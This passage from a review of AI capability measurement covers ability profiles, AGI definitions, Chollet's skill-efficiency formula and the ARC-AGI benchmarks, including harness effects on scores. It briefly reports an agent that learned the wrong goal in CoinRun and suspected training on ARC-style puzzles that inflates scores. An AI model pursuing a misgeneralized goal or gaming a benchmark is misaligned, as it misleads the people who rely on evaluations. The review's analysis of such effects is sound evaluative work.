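| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 times |
| Comprehension and expression; spatial reasoning | About 1 | No rarer |

An ability of 4 therefore means something very different on different scales. If a profile shows equal abilities in attention and knowledge, fewer people reach that level in attention than in knowledge. Correcting the bases would fix this for most scales, but not for those where B is about 1, because their levels do not track human difficulty at all. On the scale for understanding other minds, success was even more common at higher levels, probably because there were too few questions. Romero and colleagues sensibly suggest moving some levels and writing harder questions, but the new levels would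 still depend on estimates of how untested people would do.

### Matching abilities to jobs

Even well-calibrated ability scores are of limited use to an employer who does not know what a job demands. In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues published *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, in which they profiled six AI systems on a different set of 18 abilities, including memory, planning and communication. They also asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability was for their work. They argue that employees know their own work well but are poor judges of what an unfamiliar AI system can do. The job requirements that employees report should also stay valid when a new model comes out.

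The systems' performance varied more across abilities than across model families, and different work activities needed much the same core abilities. The choice of task may therefore matter more than the choice of supplier.

Prunty and colleagues warn that an ability's importance to a job does not show the minimum level the job requires. Suppose communication carries 80% of the weight and working memory 20%. A system at level 5 in communication and level 1 in working memory has a weighted average of 4.2, while a system at level 3 in both has an average of 3. If the job needs a working memory of at least 2, only the system with the lower average can do it. Rating actual work tasks with the rubrics would reveal such requirements, but the researchers considered that impractical for most jobs. They recommend using the scores to decide where to run a trial, not as a substitute for running one.

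### Human abilities as a definition of general intelligence

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) rely on a list of human abilities, usually taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. Psychologists built this model from correlations between people's scores on different tests. It places general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrower skills at the bottom. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a proposal by 33 authors that uses the model to define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. When they applied their tests, they found a "jagged" profile, strong where knowledge matters and very weak at storing long-term memories.

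Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* instead classifies systems by how well they perform, in percentiles of human performance, and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Economic definitions of AGI depend on whether AI can replace workers, and others depend on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones applied these definitions to the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only the performance-based definition supported the claim. The definition based on human abilities did not, and the economic one was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

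A single author chose and scored the definitions. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts do not cover the systems of late 2026. The definitions would still give conflicting verdicts on newer systems, because vast knowledge can make up for a missing memory when a definition counts the tasks on which a system beats people, but not when it requires the system to match people on every broad ability.

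A list from human psychology has the advantage that AI developers did not write it to suit their own products. The main objection is that its categories describe how people differ from one another. Psychologists separate two abilities when some people are good at one and not the other. An ability that every healthy adult has hardly shows up in such data, because nobody's score stands out. Prunty and colleagues similarly argue that employers look for skills that distinguish candidates and assume basic perception and reasoning, but cannot assume these in a machine. A list derived from human differences may therefore leave out abilities that a machine lacks.

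Machines may also differ from one another along different dimensions than people do. Zhou and colleagues cite two studies that looked for common factors in language models' scores. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, while Ilić and Gignac found only one in 2024. Zhou and colleagues think the results most likely differ because the studies used different models, so neither result is conclusive.

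Researchers in this field also disagree about which human categories to keep. Zhou and colleagues say that working memory is not very informative about AI systems, but Prunty and colleagues include it among their 18 abilities. José Hernández-Orallo is an author of both studies. The *ADELE technical blog* defends choosing a moderate number of abilities in advance, on the assumption that humans, animals and machines share them to varying degrees. One test of that assumption would be whether such a list predicts machines' success on new tasks better than a rival list of the same length. Zhou and colleagues have not yet shown that theirs is the right list, because they compared their scales only with word embeddings and a fine-tuned model, neither of which uses named abilities.

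## 2019–2026: Tests of learning new tasks, from fixed puzzles to interactive games

An ability profile records what a system can do, but not how it became able to do it. One system may answer hard questions because it learns quickly, and another because its developers gave it enormous amounts of practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a given task by programming in what they know, as the student who wrote the IQ-test solver did, or by supplying more training data. He therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers had prepared for.

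### Skill divided by what went into it

For a single task, Chollet's formula is roughly

efficiency = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Skill* is how well the system performs after practice. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of a good solution that the practice examples do not determine, so it is zero if the simplest rule that fits the examples also solves the test. *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system had before practice. *Experience* is the useful new information it took in during practice. Chollet defines the last three through Kolmogorov complexity. The full formula averages over possible courses of practice, then over a chosen set of tasks, the *scope*, and can give some tasks more weight than others.

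Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. The first has priors of 0.6 and experience of 0.2, so its efficiency is 0.4/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. The second has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, so its efficiency is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1, and it counts as twice as intelligent. Legg and Hutter's Υ would not distinguish them on this basis, because an agent with the right behaviour built in gets full credit.

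Like Υ, Chollet's formula is uncomputable and depends on a reference machine. A tester would also need to know how much of the solution a system already contains, which is very hard to determine for a language model trained on much of the internet. The formula is therefore more useful for designing tests than for scoring them. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill is also disputed. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that such efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence.

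### A scale built around people

Chollet argued from the no-free-lunch theorems that any system, even a person, can be general only relative to some scope of tasks. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points but bad at finding a long one, although the two problems are mathematically alike. He chose the range of tasks that humans can learn as his scope rather than seeking a universal test, and he acknowledged that this made the measure relative to humans.

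He also tried to fix the priors instead of measuring them. His puzzles draw only on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic notions people have from early childhood. These include object persistence, simple geometry such as inside and outside, and the idea that some things act with a purpose. If every test-taker has these notions and little other useful knowledge, differences in score should reflect differences in learning.

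This works for comparing machines with people, but it doesn't serve the aim of universal psychometrics. A machine without the notion of an object would fail the puzzles however quickly it learned, and a machine that excelled at tasks no human can learn would get no credit for them. A machine may also have too much prior knowledge if its developers have trained it on similar puzzles.

### Fixed puzzles, 2019 to 2026

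Chollet published his puzzles as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell correct. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains green lines on a black background, some of which form closed loops. The second grid is the same except that the area inside each loop is yellow.

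In the first public contest, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best score in the 2024 contest was 53.5%, from a method that continued to train the model on each puzzle's examples during the test. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason before answering, also made progress. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules, and people need about 300 seconds for each, compared with 30 for the earlier puzzles.

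A month later, o3 solved about 3% of the new puzzles (forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*), while people solved 60% on average. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% for a single model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, when Astra also scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

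Contest entrants work under tighter limits, without internet access and on modest hardware. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24% in 2025. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% in the results announced on December 4, 2026. Three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In that entry, several copies of an open model wrote and tested small programs for each puzzle, and another process revised their answers. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than one breakthrough.

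These scores are above those of ordinary people. In a study mentioned in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 required that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, which checks that people can solve the puzzles but doesn't measure how well a typical person does on them.

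It is harder to judge whether the models learn new rules efficiently. Every puzzle is unique, but all have the same form, so a company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, perhaps millions of times. Chollet wanted to exclude skill gained through this kind of practice. The foundation believes this has happened, whether deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' numbering of colours, although nobody had told the model what the numbers meant. The passage is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but it doesn't show how much they raised the score.

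Aguilera Briones makes a related objection, that the puzzles may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. In the 2026 contest, a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, very small by current standards, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which gives the objection some support.

### Holding back whole worlds

Other researchers tried to prevent preparation by keeping entire environments secret. The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition whose organisers included José Hernández-Orallo, placed agents in a simulated three-dimensional arena with food, walls, ramps and danger zones. Entrants could train with the arena and its objects but did not see the tests. The organisers adapted these from experiments on animals. In some tests, food disappears behind a wall, and the agent has to act as if the food were still there.

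*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 AI agents, including the competition's two best. The children and the agents did about equally well at basic navigation, and both did badly at using tools. The children were clearly better at taking detours, working out where food was by ruling out other places, and keeping track of hidden objects. The tests therefore separated people from learning algorithms, which the 2011 test of cells and arrows had failed to do. But the arena resembles the world children already know, so their prior knowledge, which Chollet calls priors, may account for much of their lead.

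New environments take less work to make when a program generates them. Cobbe and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, presented Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels are generated from random numbers. An agent trains on some levels of a game and is tested on others from the same generator. Agents that trained on few levels did much worse on new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In another experiment, agents that trained on levels in a fixed order appeared to improve steadily, but when the levels came in random order, their performance showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

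However many new levels a test uses, it covers only what the level generator varies. In Procgen's game CoinRun, the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which is always at the far end of the level. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It could still jump over obstacles but had learned the wrong goal, which ordinary test levels would not have revealed.

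### Games without instructions

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with 135 varied games, hand-made by an in-house studio. Of these, 25 are public. The other 110 are secret, harder, and deliberately use different mechanics. To check that a game was new, the designers asked whether one program could solve both it and an existing game while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. This applies the idea behind the C-test that things with a short joint description have something in common.

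A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The possible actions vary by game and may include five keys, an undo command and clicking on a cell. The original prompt for AI models began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Players are told which actions are available, but not what those actions do or what counts as winning. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's environments gave a reward after every action, but here the main sign of success is finishing a level, so the player has to guess the goal.

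An action counts only if the player submits it to the game. Reasoning, calculation and the use of other software cost nothing. The score for a completed level is

level score = (human baseline / number of actions)²

where the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level, taking the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. Level 5 counts five times as much as level 1, and an unfinished level scores zero. This is how an agent might do in a game with five levels:

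| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1/15 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2/15 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3/15 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4/15 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 5/15 |

The agent's score for the game is 27%. Without the squaring it would be 41%, and if only completing levels mattered it would be 67%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* lets an agent that beats the baseline earn up to 1.15 for a level, which can make up for a slightly weak score on another level. But the agent's score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completed, so the overall maximum is 100%.

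The measure rewards efficiency, as Chollet's does, but it counts only experience and leaves out priors, the other input in his formula. The designers rely on the novelty of the games to keep priors small. The measure also ignores how much computation a system uses, as Legg and Hutter's did.

### Who the human players were

The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions, without selecting for special skills. Participants received about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the foundation's paper reports 486 across all 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, each seeing it for the first time and having one attempt. The foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

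The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least one person solved each game. On the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players of one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The private games are harder. In sp80, two of the twelve players completed all six levels, and most of the others stopped early. Even if all twelve had matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average score would have been at most about 35%.

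The forum post *momom2's shortform* compares this method to "p-hacking", or adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. It argues that the scoring guarantees high human scores, penalises anything below them and hides anything above. The last two points are partly right, since an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and no score can exceed 100%. The first point is right about the headline comparison. A fair comparison would set the average score of all the human players beside the model's average. The difference would hardly have mattered at launch, when models scored below 1%, but a model scoring 40% or 50% may already be doing better than a typical visitor to the testing centre.

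The foundation loosened the baseline from the second-best human player on each level to the median player, after finding that a lucky early choice could decide who came second. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the 55 private games the foundation uses to test commercial models. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. The table, from the foundation's list of results, compares the same models on fixed puzzles and interactive games.

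| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

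Success on fixed puzzles is a poor predictor of success in the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, score almost the same on both sets of puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. GPT-5.6 did better than Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 but far worse on ARC-AGI-3. Exploring, remembering and guessing the goal clearly require skills that completing a grid does not. But the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that that model's puzzle scores come from its maximum reasoning setting and its game score from a lower one. The software around the models also differed, which matters much more than the reasoning setting.

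### What a model is allowed to remember

A language model needs other software, called a *harness*, to show it the game, pass on its moves and control what it remembers between turns. In July 2026 OpenAI objected to the official harness, under which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and had older material summarised when it grew too long. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of the game cd82. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels, as 8 of 11 people had done.

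The foundation answered that it uses one standard harness so that comparisons between companies are fair. It has since published two scores, one with the standard harness and one with a "provider adapter". The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses the company's own method for handling long conversations.

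| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, and the other standard scores come from Faisal. The adapter score for Fable 5.2 comes from the foundation's list, which uses adapter scores for the other three models. The choice of harness changes which model comes first. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and trails it by about 2 with the adapter.

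For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than longer reasoning. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned before each move, and it did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. At the maximum setting, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people less than $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

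The standard harness is the cleaner way to compare models, although it penalises those that rely on reasoning they can't write into their notes. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players could remember their earlier moves. By the field's definition of an agent, a model that loses part of its history every turn is a different agent from one that keeps it, so the score belongs to the combination of model and harness.

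Some harnesses give a model much more than memory. One called PRO-LONG let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, and the model built tools such as a maze solver and a program for predicting patrols. The foundation points out that its human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. Frieder's contest entry saved files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without any further training on the test games.

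### Prompts, pictures and the number of moves

Small changes to the test can also affect scores. Before Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5%, the foundation had reworded the prompt to invite models to carry information forward. It decided not to retest the six earlier models because this would have cost about $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. The record is therefore not strictly comparable with their scores.

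Most people would find a picture easier to read than thousands of numbers, and the same may be true of some models. *VISTA* (2026) describes a harness that shows models the games as images. The foundation argues that the input format does not limit models' performance, because Opus 4.6, using a harness from Duke University, scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 through the usual interface. That is good evidence that a model can succeed with the usual format, but a different format could still make success more likely or cheaper.

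Which kind of agent scores best depends on how many moves are allowed. In a trial contest in 2025, an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, as *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that completed 18 levels by learning which actions changed the screen and trying as many of them as it could. Under the current scoring formula, an agent gets 0.01% for a level if it takes 1,000 actions where a person takes 10.

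The foundation now also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed at that point would earn only 4%. This overlooks the later levels, which a stopped model never reaches. Suppose a model needs six times the human number of actions on level 2 of a five-level game, but then understands the game and matches people on the other levels. The limit would reduce its score from 87% to 7%.

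### Practice on the public games

Developers can study the 25 public games, so the foundation does not report official scores on them. To show why, it released a harness that scores 100% by replaying recorded human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a July 2026 entry, Tycho, that also scored 100% on the public games, in its case by building and testing a model of each game's rules. At that time the best official score on the private games was 30%.

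The foundation also took harnesses that researchers had built for three public games and tested them on the rest. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on the variant of tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with and without it. The foundation takes this as clear evidence that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. However, half of the human players finished tr87 and only 2 of 14 finished bp35, so the harness may have failed on bp35 partly because the game is harder.

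Private games prevent this kind of preparation, but a company could still train a model on large numbers of invented games of the same type, as companies may already have done with the puzzles, and an outside tester could not easily tell. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, and others can inspect its system because prize-winners must publish their work. Nobody outside the companies can calculate how much practice went into the commercial models that score near 100%, a quantity in the denominator of Chollet's formula.
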